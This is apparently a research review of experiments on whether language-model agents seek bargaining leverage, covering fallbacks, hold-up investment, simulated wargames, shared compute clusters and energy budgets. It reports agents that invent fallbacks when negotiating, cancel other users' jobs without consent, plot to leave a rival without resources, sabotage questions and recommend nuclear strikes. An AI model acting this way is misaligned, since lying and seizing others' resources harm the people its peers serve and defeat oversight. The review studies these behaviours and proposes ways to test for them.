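A fallback can give a group leverage through refusal alone if the other side expects the refusal. If the requesting group's fallback had been 50 instead of 42, its representative would have rejected the compromise worth 47, and only the requested plan would have been acceptable to all three groups. A proposer who foresaw this would have had to give that group 58. If the proposer had ignored the veto, it would have made the same offer as before, the vote would have failed, and the better fallback would have changed only what the group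 received afterward.

A fallback gives a party no protection if the others can outvote it. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, Ali compared majority and unanimous votes in games where the groups' interests conflicted. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left at least one group worse off than its fallback would have. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both helped everyone.

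### Patience and market power

The newer experiments give better evidence that agents respond to bargaining strength, though mostly to a different kind of strength. Liang and Xu told the agents in their prompts how patient each side was, meaning how much of a deal's value it kept if agreement took another round. These patience levels accounted for 90% of the variation in how the two sides divided the gains, counting only variation that Liang and Xu could trace to their design. The models' capability, the buyer's type and who made the first offer accounted for the rest.

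Theory predicts a large effect. In the standard model of alternating offers, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, the first proposer offers just enough that the responder would gain nothing by waiting a round to make an offer of its own. If a dollar in the next round is worth δ₁ to the proposer now and δ₂ to the responder, the proposer's share of the gains is

(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

When both values are 0.9, the proposer gets 53%. The proposer gets 71% if only the responder's value falls to 0.8, and 36% if only its own does. Liang and Xu's game is more complicated because the buyer has private information, but patience gives an advantage for the same reason.

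Liang and Xu point out that a firm can write any level of patience into its agent's prompt, regardless of how much delay would hurt the firm. It can therefore strengthen its bargaining position without giving anything up, although the best setting differed between models and between buyers and sellers. This comes close to the third and fourth conditions, but the firm is seeking the leverage, and the agent only bargains with the patience level it was given.

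Market alternatives can also change the terms of a deal. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), buyers did worse with every model when the seller had a monopoly, and prices rose. This looks like an effect of a poor fallback, since a buyer facing a monopolist has no other seller to turn to. It also suggests that the weak effects in the house sale came partly from how Shah and colleagues described the fallbacks, not only from the models.

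Better models seem to be better bargainers in general. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. More capable agents reached more efficient deals and took more from weaker opponents, though letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested 13 agents against a simulated opponent, with both fallbacks set at zero. The leading models closed nearly every deal that could benefit both sides, but differed in how much they gained. Models also have habits that affect the split, so skill at extracting gains and general capability don't fully explain the results. When Liang and Xu had one model play both sides, buyers averaged 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. An observer who saw only one of these splits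 could easily mistake a model's habit for leverage.

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) comes fairly close to changing only the fallbacks. Two agents running on Gemma3-12B, a small Google model, bargained over road space on behalf of self-driving and human-driven vehicles. If they did not agree within five rounds, each side got a share proportional to its number of vehicles. The researchers varied those numbers across 45 traffic states, and the agents agreed in 69.4% of 1,080 negotiations. The researchers mainly analyzed how the agents reached or missed agreement, not whether the shares followed the fallbacks.

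Even if the shares had followed the fallbacks, the cause would be unclear, because a side with twice as many vehicles might also seem to deserve twice as much road. Nash's rule offers a way to distinguish leverage from fairness. Road space lost a tenth of its value each round, so after five rounds fallback shares of 67% and 33% would be worth 44% and 22% of the whole road. Nash's rule would then give the larger side 50 + (44 − 22)/2 = 61% in an immediate deal, while proportional fairness would give it 67%.

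### Why a fixed fallback can't reveal leverage-seeking

As in the negotiations that Zhu and colleagues collected, the agents in these experiments can't improve their real fallbacks, so the results show whether an agent uses leverage, not whether it would give something up to get it. Some agents did lie about their fallbacks. In the original house sale, o4-mini invented a fallback in 7% of negotiations and GPT-4.1-nano in 5%, compared with 3% for people.

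An agent that uses a fallback poorly might still seek one. It might have learned from business advice that a good negotiator secures an alternative first, but fail to mention that alternative during the talks. It might also want a better fallback as insurance. Without the extra counts, 54 of the 60 votes in Ali's final experiment failed, so adding 8 points to a group's fallback would have been worth about 7 points on average, even if no proposer had changed its offer.

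*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) lets a buyer invest before bargaining. An experiment could similarly let agents pay for a better fallback, but it would have to distinguish paying for insurance against failed talks from paying for leverage. For example, an arbitrator could impose Nash's split whenever the talks failed. The agents would then always get a deal and have no need for insurance, but a better fallback would still bring a larger share. The experimenter could then apply the fixed-split test to any agent that kept paying.

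## Agents that can invest or arm before terms are settled

Recent models can plan for a price negotiation that hasn't started yet. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, an experiment from October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol traded with each other, and the seller could spend money before anyone set a price. The experiment tested the foresight that leverage-seeking would require, but not leverage-seeking itself, because the spending improved the product without changing the seller's fallback.

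### Spending before the price is set

The seller has one unit, such as a water treatment system for an aquarium, which is worth 10 to the buyer and nothing to anyone else. (Amounts are in thousands of dollars.) The seller can spend 8 to adapt the unit to the buyer's site, which raises its value to the buyer to 22. This adds 12 of value, so the pair gains 4 overall. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the unit, but no court could verify it, so they can't write a contract that makes the price depend on it.

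Economists solve such a game by working backwards from the last move, which without a contract is the seller's answer to the buyer's price. A seller with no other customer does better by accepting 1 than by refusing, whether or not it has already spent the 8, so the buyer has no reason to offer more than 1. A seller who foresees this expects 1 − 8 = −7 from adapting the unit and 1 from leaving it alone. It therefore doesn't adapt the unit, and the pair loses the extra value, an outcome known as the hold-up problem.

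An option to buy at 15 solves the problem if the buyer has no other way to get the unit. The buyer will use the option on an adapted unit, where it gains 22 − 15 = 7, but not on an unadapted one, where it would lose 5. Adapting then earns the seller 15 − 8 = 7 instead of nothing. This fails if the buyer can let the option lapse and name its own price. The buyer could then pay 1 for an adapted unit and gain 21 instead of 7, so the seller again has no reason to adapt.

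A contract that fixes the price at 15 fails for a different reason. The seller gets 15 either way, so it saves the 8, and the buyer refuses to sign because it would be paying 15 for a unit worth 10.

| Terms | Seller's profit if it adapts | Seller's profit if it doesn't | Pairs in which people adapted | Pairs in which agents adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | −7 | 1 | 41.5% | 0% |
| No contract, but the prompt mentions 15 as a common price | −7 | 1 | not tested | 0% |
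| Fixed price of 15, if the buyer signs | 7 | 15 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option at 15, no renegotiation | 7 | 0 | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option at 15, renegotiation allowed | −7 | 1 | 67.2% | 0% |

The figures for people come from a laboratory experiment that Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz published in 2011. A renegotiable option raised people's investment a good deal, even though the buyer was free to ignore it. Hoppe and Schmitz think the contract gave both sides an idea of what each was entitled to. The agents showed no sign of this. Sellers adapted in all 288 games with the binding option and in none of the 864 games with a renegotiable option, a reference price or no contract. One Opus seller explained, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

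No seller adapted without a binding option, so the researchers could not see from those games what a buyer would have paid for an adapted unit. They asked buyers separately, after telling them that the seller had already adapted. The buyers offered at most $1,000, whether the unit was worth $22,000 or, in a version with every amount tripled, $66,000. None of them used the renegotiable option. The sellers were therefore right to expect almost nothing for an adapted unit.

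The researchers had told every agent to maximise its company's profit, and that instruction alone might have produced this behaviour. In a second experiment they removed it and also stopped asking sellers to estimate their revenue before deciding. Sellers still adapted every time when the binding option was available, and never did when there was no contract or only a renegotiable one. But the agents still acted as a company's sales or purchasing agent, and half of the prompts still described the payoffs as profit.

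The models' choices might also have come from economics textbooks in their training data, which teach that an option protects investment. To check, the researchers changed the numbers so that following this lesson would be a mistake. In one game, the unadapted unit was worth 14 and the option price was 10, so the buyer would have bought it anyway and adapting would only have added a cost. None of the 48 sellers in games of this kind adapted.

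In a further test, the agent was a buyer who could invest before dealing with an automated pricing program. In one case, spending 0, 15, 30 or 45 made the deal worth 80, 145, 167.5 or 172.5 to the agent. If the agent sets the price, it can pay 0.5 and keep the rest, so it should spend 30. If the program sets the price, it charges all but 0.5 of the value, so the agent loses whatever it spent. Opus and Sol invested only when they set the price, and they chose the best level in all 768 decisions. Two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, also almost never invested when the program set the price. When they set it themselves, Luna fell short of the attainable 137 by an average of 88.9, and Haiku by 31.8. Luna's shortfall came mostly from offering far more than the program required.

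Opus and Sol can therefore foresee how bargaining power will divide a gain, and they decide what to spend accordingly. But nothing they could buy would have changed a fallback. An adapted unit is worthless to every other customer, so a seller who adapts and then fails to agree loses 8. The rules also stated every payoff in figures, and each pair met only once. These conditions made the task much easier than the house sale, where Shah and colleagues gave small models fallbacks without a stated value and the models mostly ignored them.

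The agents did the opposite of what the fixed-split test looks for. Sellers spent money when the contract settled the price and stopped when the price was open, because the buyer would have taken whatever their spending added. Both patterns depend on the same forecast of how the talks will end, so Opus and Sol would probably buy a better fallback if offered one at a low enough price, but nobody has yet made them that offer.

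### Simulated states that build up their forces

Arms can win a state better terms without a fight, so simulated states are an obvious place to look for leverage-seeking. Researchers have been putting language models in charge of such states for several years. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran wargames in which eight copies of one model each governed a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Every day, each copy chose from 27 kinds of action, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, all of which are now long out of date.

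With all five models, the countries tended to increase their military capacity, even when the game began without a conflict. They could have disarmed instead, which would have improved other variables the game tracked, such as political stability. In rare cases the build-up ended in a nuclear strike. GPT-3.5, playing a country called Red, planned one to remove the threat from a neighbour that had just acquired nuclear weapons.

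The wargame gave the countries conflicting goals and a way to strengthen themselves, but no particular resource to divide and no settlement to reach. The results don't connect arming with better terms. Rivera and colleagues speculate that the models equated military spending with power and security, which fits arming for leverage and arming for defense equally well. They also suggest that the models had learned from scholarship that pays more attention to how conflicts escalate than to how they calm down. If so, the models may have been imitating the states described in that scholarship.

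This behaviour changed easily in a later rerun. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of the wargame with one small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the model's temperature (a setting that controls how random its output is) from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. At the original temperature, asking the model to write down ways of reducing the risk before it acted cut the score by 57%. Neither change affected what a country stood to gain from arming.

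Part of the temperature effect may come from the scoring. A peaceful action scores −2 and a nuclear strike scores 60, so a model that picked actions at random would look aggressive. Random choice explains the steady growth of military capacity less well, because one action in the game raised capacity by a point and another lowered it by the same amount.

Newer models play such games much more cunningly. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play out 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model announced an intention and chose an action that didn't have to match it. The models bluffed, and they reasoned about what their opponents believed. None ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence.

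Threats in Payne's games more often provoked escalation than compliance, so they were a poor source of leverage. Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 was fairly passive in open-ended games and lost all of them. In games with a deadline, it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid losing, and it won 75% of them. A model that only copied warlike texts would probably change less when given a deadline. But trying to avoid defeat is enough to explain the change, without assuming that GPT-5.2 was also seeking better terms in a later settlement.

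### Fear, gain and imitation

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) reduced the problem to a repeated choice between attacking and doing nothing. Two agents choose independently in each period, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. From best to worst, the outcomes for each agent are attacking alone, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played every version of the game 20 times against a copy of itself.

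| Version | Games that ended in attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, number of periods unknown | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know that there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can send public messages | 42.5% |

All the games ended within ten periods, so telling the agents this changed only what they knew. An agent that reasons backwards will see no reason for restraint in the tenth period, because there is no future cooperation to protect. If both agents will attack in the tenth period anyway, restraint in the ninth protects nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. In 60 of these 80 games, the attack came in the first period.

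Each agent was more likely to attack in the version with three agents. By the end of the game, 62% of agents had attacked in that version, compared with 49% in the basic version. Because these are percentages of agents, the increase is not simply the result of having one more possible attacker, which would raise the number of attacks even if each agent behaved as before.

The effect of messages is harder to explain. Most of the difference arose in the first period, when 33 games ended in attack, compared with 51 in the basic version. The agents couldn't read each other's messages until the second period, so reassuring messages can't have caused that early difference. The agents may have held back because they expected to be able to talk, or because a prompt that mentions communication sounds more cooperative.

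The models also differed greatly. Across all four versions, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in attack. Sonnet never attacked in the basic version or the one with messages, but all its games ended in attack when it was given the number of periods. Some of these differences may come from how the models interpreted the rules, since peace is worth prolonging if the payoffs from successive periods add up, and the prompt doesn't specify whether they do.

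Chupilkin's ranking of the outcomes gives both a greedy agent and a fearful one reason to attack. Attacking brings the best outcome instead of the second best if the other agent does nothing, and avoids the worst if the other agent attacks. GPT-5 gave both reasons in one sentence when explaining a choice in the three-agent version. Chupilkin sorted the agents' private explanations by their wording and found that 27.9% were about precaution or striking first in the basic version, and 34.4% in the three-agent version. These explanations are useful hints, but a model can write one that had little to do with its choice.

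Under a different ranking of outcomes, either fear or gain would be the only motive for attacking. If mutual restraint were the best outcome, an agent would have no reason to attack unless it expected the other to. If mutual attack were the worst outcome, an agent that expected an attack would do better to hold back, and the only reason to attack would be the hope of catching the other off guard.

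Neither version would reveal leverage-seeking, because the agents never settle on terms. An attack ends the game, and the agents have no earlier stage in which to build up their forces and then ask for more.

Another possibility is imitation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested for something like it by changing the language of a prompt. Nine models advised a fictional country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a contest with a rival that had none. A strike guaranteed victory, and the rival could not retaliate. When the two countries were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs.

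Translation errors can't explain the whole effect. In a scenario where the country was already well ahead, Touchent gave Sonnet the same English prompt and told it to reason in either English or Japanese. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned morality or civilians, although the prompt mentioned neither.

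The payoffs were the same in every language, so something Sonnet had learned from human texts must have affected its choice, in this case by leading it to show restraint. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language, and four of them in nearly all, which is also what a model would do if it simply calculated how to win. An experimenter can't tell whether a model's choices in a wargame reflect incentives or imitation without testing that particular model.

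### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared how language-model agents invest in a better fallback when the split is open and when it is fixed. The closest experiment, reported in *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior* (Morita and Servátka, 2018), used people. A seller started with 10 tokens and could spend them to raise their fallback from 0 to 25, 35 or 65, depending on the version. A buyer then made a single offer to divide 100 tokens. If the seller refused, they got their fallback and the buyer got nothing.

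| Fallback on sale | Sellers who bought it | Average offer to a seller without it | Average offer to a seller with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 44.1% | 37.9 | 39.7 |
| 35 | 57.1% | 38.1 | 43.9 |
| 65 | 84.4% | 45.1 | 56.2 |

If everyone cared only about money, a buyer would offer nothing to a seller without a fallback and 25 to a seller with a fallback of 25. Every seller should then pay the 10 that a fallback costs. Real buyers were more generous to sellers who had not paid, so fallbacks of 25 and 35 raised the average offer by less than they cost. The fallback of 65 paid for itself, because its owner could refuse a lower offer and take the 65.

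About half of the sellers who could buy one of the smaller fallbacks did so, although it lost them money on average. They may have expected lower offers than buyers actually made, or wanted protection against an insulting offer. Morita and Servátka varied the size of the fallback and, in a second experiment, whether the seller or a computer chose it. They never fixed the split in advance, so their results can't show how much sellers would have paid for a fallback that had no effect on the offer.

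Opus and Sol would probably follow the theory more closely. As buyers in the hold-up experiment, they almost never offered more than 1 to a seller with no alternative. Against such a buyer, a fallback of 25 would be worth nearly 25 to the seller.

People also arm themselves when they could be producing something to share. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, gave pairs of students five units each to divide between defence and a common pot, to which the researchers added one unit. The students then bargained over the pot. If they failed to agree, a random draw gave all of it to one of them, and in one version each student's chance of winning was proportional to their spending on defence. A pair that spent nothing on defence would have had 11 units to share. The students spent an average of 3.33 units each on defence, close to the 3 that theory predicts,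 which left about 4.3 in the pot.

In that game, defence improved a student's chances in the draw, and it may also have made the other student more willing to concede. An experiment on leverage has to separate these two effects.

The investment example from the start, in which a party pays 10 to raise its fallback from 0 to 40, can do this with some added rules. Two agents divide 100, and only one can buy the better fallback. In the open version they negotiate, and an arbitrator imposes Nash's split if they disagree, so buying the fallback raises the agent's share from 50 to 70. In the fixed version each agent gets 50 whatever its fallback. The experimenter runs each version twice, once with a deal that is certain to go through and once with a deal that has an even chance of collapsing afterwards, in which case each agent gets its fallback instead.

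This is how much the agent gains on average by paying, after subtracting the 10:

| | Deal certain to go through | Even chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Split fixed at 50 each | −10 | +10 |
| Split open | +10 | +20 |

When the deal is certain to go through, a fallback is useless as insurance, so an agent that invests in one only when the split is open is seeking leverage. An agent that invests in these games whether the split is open or fixed is acting out of habit or has misunderstood the rules. If an agent never invests for leverage and also declines to invest when the split is fixed but the deal may collapse, it probably hasn't understood what a fallback is worth.

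A follow-up to the hold-up experiment could raise the price of the fallback to 25, more than the 20 it adds to the agent's share. An agent that kept buying it would be applying a rule of thumb, perhaps one from business advice. The experimenter should also avoid words such as "BATNA" that might bring that advice to mind, and repeat the games in several languages, since language affected Sonnet so much.

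Agents that are told the arbitrator's formula can calculate what a fallback is worth, which makes the task easier. An agent that paid for a fallback under those conditions might still overlook its value in an ordinary negotiation. A second set of games without the formula would test whether the agent can work out that value itself, but a refusal to pay in those games would be harder to interpret.

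Simulated states could take the same test if their weapons cost something. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) analyses a suitable game. Two countries have R units each to divide between arms and production, and they share the total output in proportion to their arms:

payoff = (own arms ÷ total arms) × (2R − total arms)

If neither country arms, they share the output equally, so with R = 100 each gets 100. In equilibrium, when each country does the best it can given what the other does, each puts 50 into arms and ends up with 50.

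A country that prepares for the worst puts fewer units into arms than the 50 of a strategic response. The worst opponent puts all 100 of its units into arms and produces nothing, so the only output to share is the country's own. The country's best choice against that opponent is to put about 41 units into arms and the rest into production. If both countries do this, each gets about 59 units of output. The number of units an agent puts into arms could therefore help distinguish extreme caution from a strategic response, but an experimenter would need many games because 41 is close to 50.

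In the fixed version, each country would get half of the output no matter how many arms it had. Buying arms would only reduce the amount to share, so an agent that bought them anyway would be imitating real states or misreading the rules. In the open version, the countries would first negotiate over the output. If the talks failed, they would divide it according to their arms and lose some of it in the process. The potential loss would give them a reason to settle, and their arms would determine what each would get without a deal.

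Even a clear result would only show what agents do when the experimenter offers them a fallback. An agent doing real work would have to notice for itself that a spare machine or a login could strengthen its position, and then go and get it. The experiment would be closer to that situation if it hid the purchase among dozens of ordinary actions instead of asking the agent whether it wants to buy a fallback.

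## Teams of agents drawing on one compute budget

Agents at work rarely get an explicit offer of a better fallback. They start jobs, cancel jobs and send messages, and any of these actions might also strengthen their bargaining position. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies how well teams of agents coordinate in this kind of situation. Each agent worked for a different person, all of them shared one supply of a resource, and in the main setting any agent could stop another's jobs. The researchers gave the agents no instructions about bargaining.

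### A night on a shared cluster

In the main setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each leave an agent in charge of a queue of computing jobs overnight. The jobs share one budget of output tokens, which is smaller than the total demand. In one scenario, four researchers want 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million.

| User | Jobs | Tokens wanted | What the user tells the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
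| Nadia | 40 tests of a product | 72 million | Executives need them for a launch decision on Monday |
| Viktor | 10 experiments for a paper | 54 million | They should have priority, though the later ones add less |
| Omar | 40 routine checks | 72 million | Drop as many as necessary |
| Rosa | A build in two stages | 90 million | Friday would be fine |

The jobs start automatically, so the agents mainly have to decide what to stop. An agent can change how many workers run a job and cancel any job on the cluster, including other users'. A log records who cancelled what. A cancelled job loses its progress, and the tokens it used can't be recovered.

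If nobody steps in, none of the overnight jobs will finish. At their planned speed, they use a total of about 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget lasts a little over five hours. Rosa's first stage needs seven and a half hours, and the other users' jobs need fifteen. If all the jobs start together, then after about two hours there are too few tokens left to complete all of Nadia's tests, even if the agents cancel everything else.

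Paliskara and colleagues gave each job a value that reflected its user's priorities, without showing the agents the figures. A team's score was the value of its finished jobs as a share of the best possible total. The researchers compared teams with a coordinator, a single agent that received every user's request and managed all the jobs. These were the average scores over 25 scenarios for Claude Sonnet 5, and over the 22 that provider errors left usable for Claude Opus 5:

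| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents without messages | 7% | 2% |
| Separate agents with messages | 30% | 12% |
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |

With Opus 5, the coordinator beat the team with messages in every usable scenario. With each of the other four models, it won 18 to 22 of the 25 scenarios. The exact job values were somewhat arbitrary, but replacing them with random values in the same order of priority changed these counts by at most two.

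### Idle agents and cancelled jobs

Much of the loss came from agents that did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took at least one action during the night, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did, or fewer than two agents per team. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Larger teams also scored lower, and the researchers linked this mainly to tokens used on jobs that never finished, but also to low participation and late starts.

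When nine agents in ten never act, neglect is a simpler explanation than tactics. Waiting could be a tactic, since an agent that does nothing keeps its own jobs running while others decide what to give up. But this works only if another agent gives something up, and an agent holding out on purpose would have good reason to tell the others.

On average, the GPT and Qwen models each made between 3.9 and 7.1 cuts per night in which they cancelled a peer's job, or reduced it to zero workers, without the owner's consent. Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59 and Opus 5 never did this. Sonnet 5 also judged whether the owner had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. It counted a case only if the owner had neither agreed beforehand nor heard about it afterwards.

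Cancelling a rival's job worsens what the rival will get if the agents never agree, so it could give an agent leverage. It also frees tokens at once, so an agent has reason to do it even without seeking leverage. Nights with these takeovers usually scored higher than nights without them in the same scenario, so at least some takeovers probably set the priorities that the team had failed to agree on. For example, an agent that cancelled Rosa's build would help the other three users and do her little harm.

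Comparing teams with and without messages could separate the motives, because agents without messages have nobody to bargain with. If they cancelled rivals' jobs just as often as agents with messages, bargaining would not be the reason. Paliskara and colleagues judged takeovers only in teams with messages, so this comparison has yet to be made.

A log in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows something closer to deliberate manoeuvring. Three agents compete for limited GPU hours and can pay extra for guaranteed priority. Agent A reasons that it can win C as an ally by letting C finish the first phase of its work and collect a payment. Eight hours at the standard rate would then remain, and C and A could take four each. A notes, "This leaves no cheap hours for Agent B."

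Agent A has its own stakes and plans several steps ahead to leave a rival worse off. But it wants the hours themselves, and the log excerpt contains no plan to trade them to B for anything. If A had offered B some of the hours in exchange for something, the alliance would have given A leverage over B.

### Could an agent hold tokens back?

In the cluster experiment, no agent could save part of the budget as leverage for later talks. The budget had no private accounts, so any tokens one agent left unspent were available to all the others. The software did have a reserve account for production emergencies, but under the rules it was empty that night. Everything also ended at nine in the morning, with no later negotiation in which savings could be useful.

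An agent could use its running jobs as leverage. Viktor's agent, for example, could keep all ten experiments going and offer to stop the least useful ones if the other agents guaranteed the first three. The other agents would do worse if they refused, so the later experiments would be useful as bargaining chips even if Viktor hardly needed their results. Paliskara and colleagues report no agent that did this or held anything back for a later deal.

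The researchers tested an instruction against holding reserves in teams with an extra agent as leader. They told the leader that unspent budget was worth nothing and that any reserve needed a stated purpose and a release time. In teams whose leader already ranked jobs by value, adding this instruction and another telling the other agents to follow the leader's decisions changed the average score by less than one percentage point. Hoarding by leaders therefore can't have lowered those teams' scores much, though the result doesn't apply to teams without a leader.

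Idle reserves may have mattered more in a related experiment, where four agents each had to get a software fix tested and merged before a deadline. An agent can hold time on a test machine while its own fix isn't ready, which it can't do with tokens in the shared budget. In the hardest scenario, where all four agents shared one machine, only two of the nine changes the researchers first tried clearly improved on the ordinary Opus 5 team. One added a leader told to hand over machine time that would otherwise go unused. Its success is consistent with the ordinary team wasting machine time, but an agent can waste time simply by being slow to finish its fix.

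The agents on the cluster therefore meet two of the four conditions for seeking leverage. They have separate stakes, and each can change its fallback, which is the work it would complete without an agreement. An agent can improve its fallback by adding workers so that its jobs finish before the tokens run out. The researchers did not vary these fallbacks, so nobody knows whether they affected what the agents agreed to. There is also no evidence that any agent acted to get better terms.

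### Why a team leader helped

The leader had no jobs of its own. In some teams only the leader could change jobs, and in others it gave advice and every agent kept its tools. The researchers told it to treat all the jobs as one portfolio, decide within fifteen minutes and put the tokens where they would do the most good. Teams with either kind of leader beat the leaderless team at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the researchers also told the leader to rank strictly by value, its teams outscored the coordinator in the scenarios with four and eight users.

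That last comparison makes the leader look better than it should, because the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone", which may have encouraged it to spread the tokens too thinly. The comparison with leaderless teams is more informative, and Paliskara and colleagues think its result is consistent with nobody in those teams taking responsibility for setting priorities.

The improvement from adding a leader doesn't rule out rivalry by itself. A leader would also help if the agents had been fighting over shares, because its decision settles who gets what. This applies even to the version where the leader only advised, because the users had told their agents to go along with it. The idle agents are better evidence against rivalry, since an agent that never acts is hardly competing.

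The merging experiment suggests that the teams lacked a set of priorities more than a leader. Teams merged the more valuable of two fixes first in 19% to 49% of pairs, while the coordinator did so in at least 97%. When the researchers gave Opus 5 agents the release manager's order of priority, but no leader, the agents' score in the hardest scenario rose from 65% to 97%. Sonnet 5 agents improved only from 55% to 67%, but they reached 95% when the researchers also told the owner of the last fix on the list to stand down. Each result for agents that knew the order comes from only about five runs.

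Agents can waste capacity without any conflict over priorities. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had a job to send to one of two services. Service A could complete six jobs and B could complete two. Telling the agents about an earlier success at A led more of them to choose it, which raised the number of completed jobs but left B idle. If all nine agents choose A, they complete six jobs, but they could complete eight by sending seven jobs to A and two to B. If they each chose A independently with the same probability, they would complete only 7.4 jobs on average even at the best probability, about 74%.

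Paliskara and colleagues came close to testing for such miscoordination in a third setting, where agents placed a group food order or booked shared lodging. One user in each group had made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish to save the others money. In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, an agent made an edit that went against this request.

The researchers reran failed cases with a software check that stopped an agent from placing the order until it had read its messages. The agents could still disagree about the order itself.

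| Change to the failed cases | Opus 5 honoured the request | Sonnet 5 honoured the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a leader can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Agents must read their messages first | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Many of these failures therefore came from agents acting before reading what the others wanted. Appointing a leader made almost no difference, presumably because the leader could also order too soon. Self-interest could explain some of the failures that remained after the check.

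Teams can also neglect a duty that their members would perform alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) traced much of the difference in safety between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check for problems affecting the whole system, and more likely to ignore or explain away the ones they found. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did. The study's tasks were different, but its findings make diffusion of responsibility more plausible than a contest for leverage as an explanation for the idle cluster agents.

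### Agents with budgets of their own

Private budgets would let an agent build up savings, which the shared cluster did not. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, gave each of five small language models its own supply of energy. Every token the model generated used some of it:

cost = 0.015 × tokens generated × √(model size in billions of weights)

A model with 4 billion weights therefore used 30 units of energy per thousand tokens, and one with 9 billion used 45. Agents earned 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions correctly. If several agents solved the same question, they split the reward equally. An agent that ran out of energy stopped, and only a donation from another agent could restart it.

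Hansen and colleagues ran the simulation with two goals, telling agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total. Each run had up to 30 rounds, and these are averages over five runs:

| | Own energy | Group's total energy |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds the three smaller agents were active | 30, 30 and 30 | 23.8, 30 and 28.8 |
| Rounds the two larger agents were active | 14.0 and 5.2 | 19.2 and 10.4 |
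| Share of actions that were donations | 0% for every agent | 0% to 29%, depending on the agent |

Under the group goal, the smaller agents spent much of their energy reviving the larger ones, and sometimes ran out themselves. This was a poor use of the group's energy, because the larger agents used more than they earned. When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra charge for larger models, no agent ran out and no agent donated under either goal.

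Agents seeking energy for themselves rarely attacked each other directly. In one version, an agent could spend 10 units of energy to make a question worthless to everyone. Only one agent did this, four times across all the runs. Sabotage also used up the agent's turn, so the agent gave up a chance to earn energy.

Self-interest was more visible in the agents' advice. Before each round, every agent recommended an action to every agent, including itself. Agents with individual goals were more likely to direct several others to the same question while avoiding it themselves. They also asked for donations of energy, though in the main version of the experiment no agent with an individual goal ever gave one. Asking for energy also made some sense under the group goal, since an agent might have expected to earn more with it.

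An agent can gain immediately by steering rivals away from a question it plans to answer. If the question is worth 800 points and a rival also solves it, the agent gets only 400. Even so, the advice helped overall. Among agents with individual goals, removing the discussion raised clashes over questions from 12.8 to 21.0 per run.

The individual goal gives the agents separate stakes, but the way they split a reward does not depend on what each has to fall back on. An agent with 5,000 units in reserve gets the same half of a shared reward as one with 50. Saving energy protects an agent against future losses but does not get it better terms. Donations come closest to bargaining, because a rich agent could offer to revive a poor one in return for part of its later earnings. But the simulation had no way to make such a promise binding, and Hansen and colleagues report no such offer.

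An experimenter could give leverage a role by letting two agents negotiate over the reward for a question that neither could solve alone. An agent with more energy could refuse offers for longer, so its savings would be an inside option. If an agent gave up profitable work to save energy before such talks, but not when the reward was always split equally, that would be evidence that the savings were for bargaining. These five small models might not be capable of this, but the same rules would work with stronger ones.

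### Competing to be selected

Agents that sell a service can influence how much work they receive without negotiating. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built markets from real data-collection tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. A seller agent wrote each tool's description. In each round, buyer agents chose a tool for each of 360 questions using only the descriptions. The researchers had already run every tool on every target, so they knew which choices would succeed.

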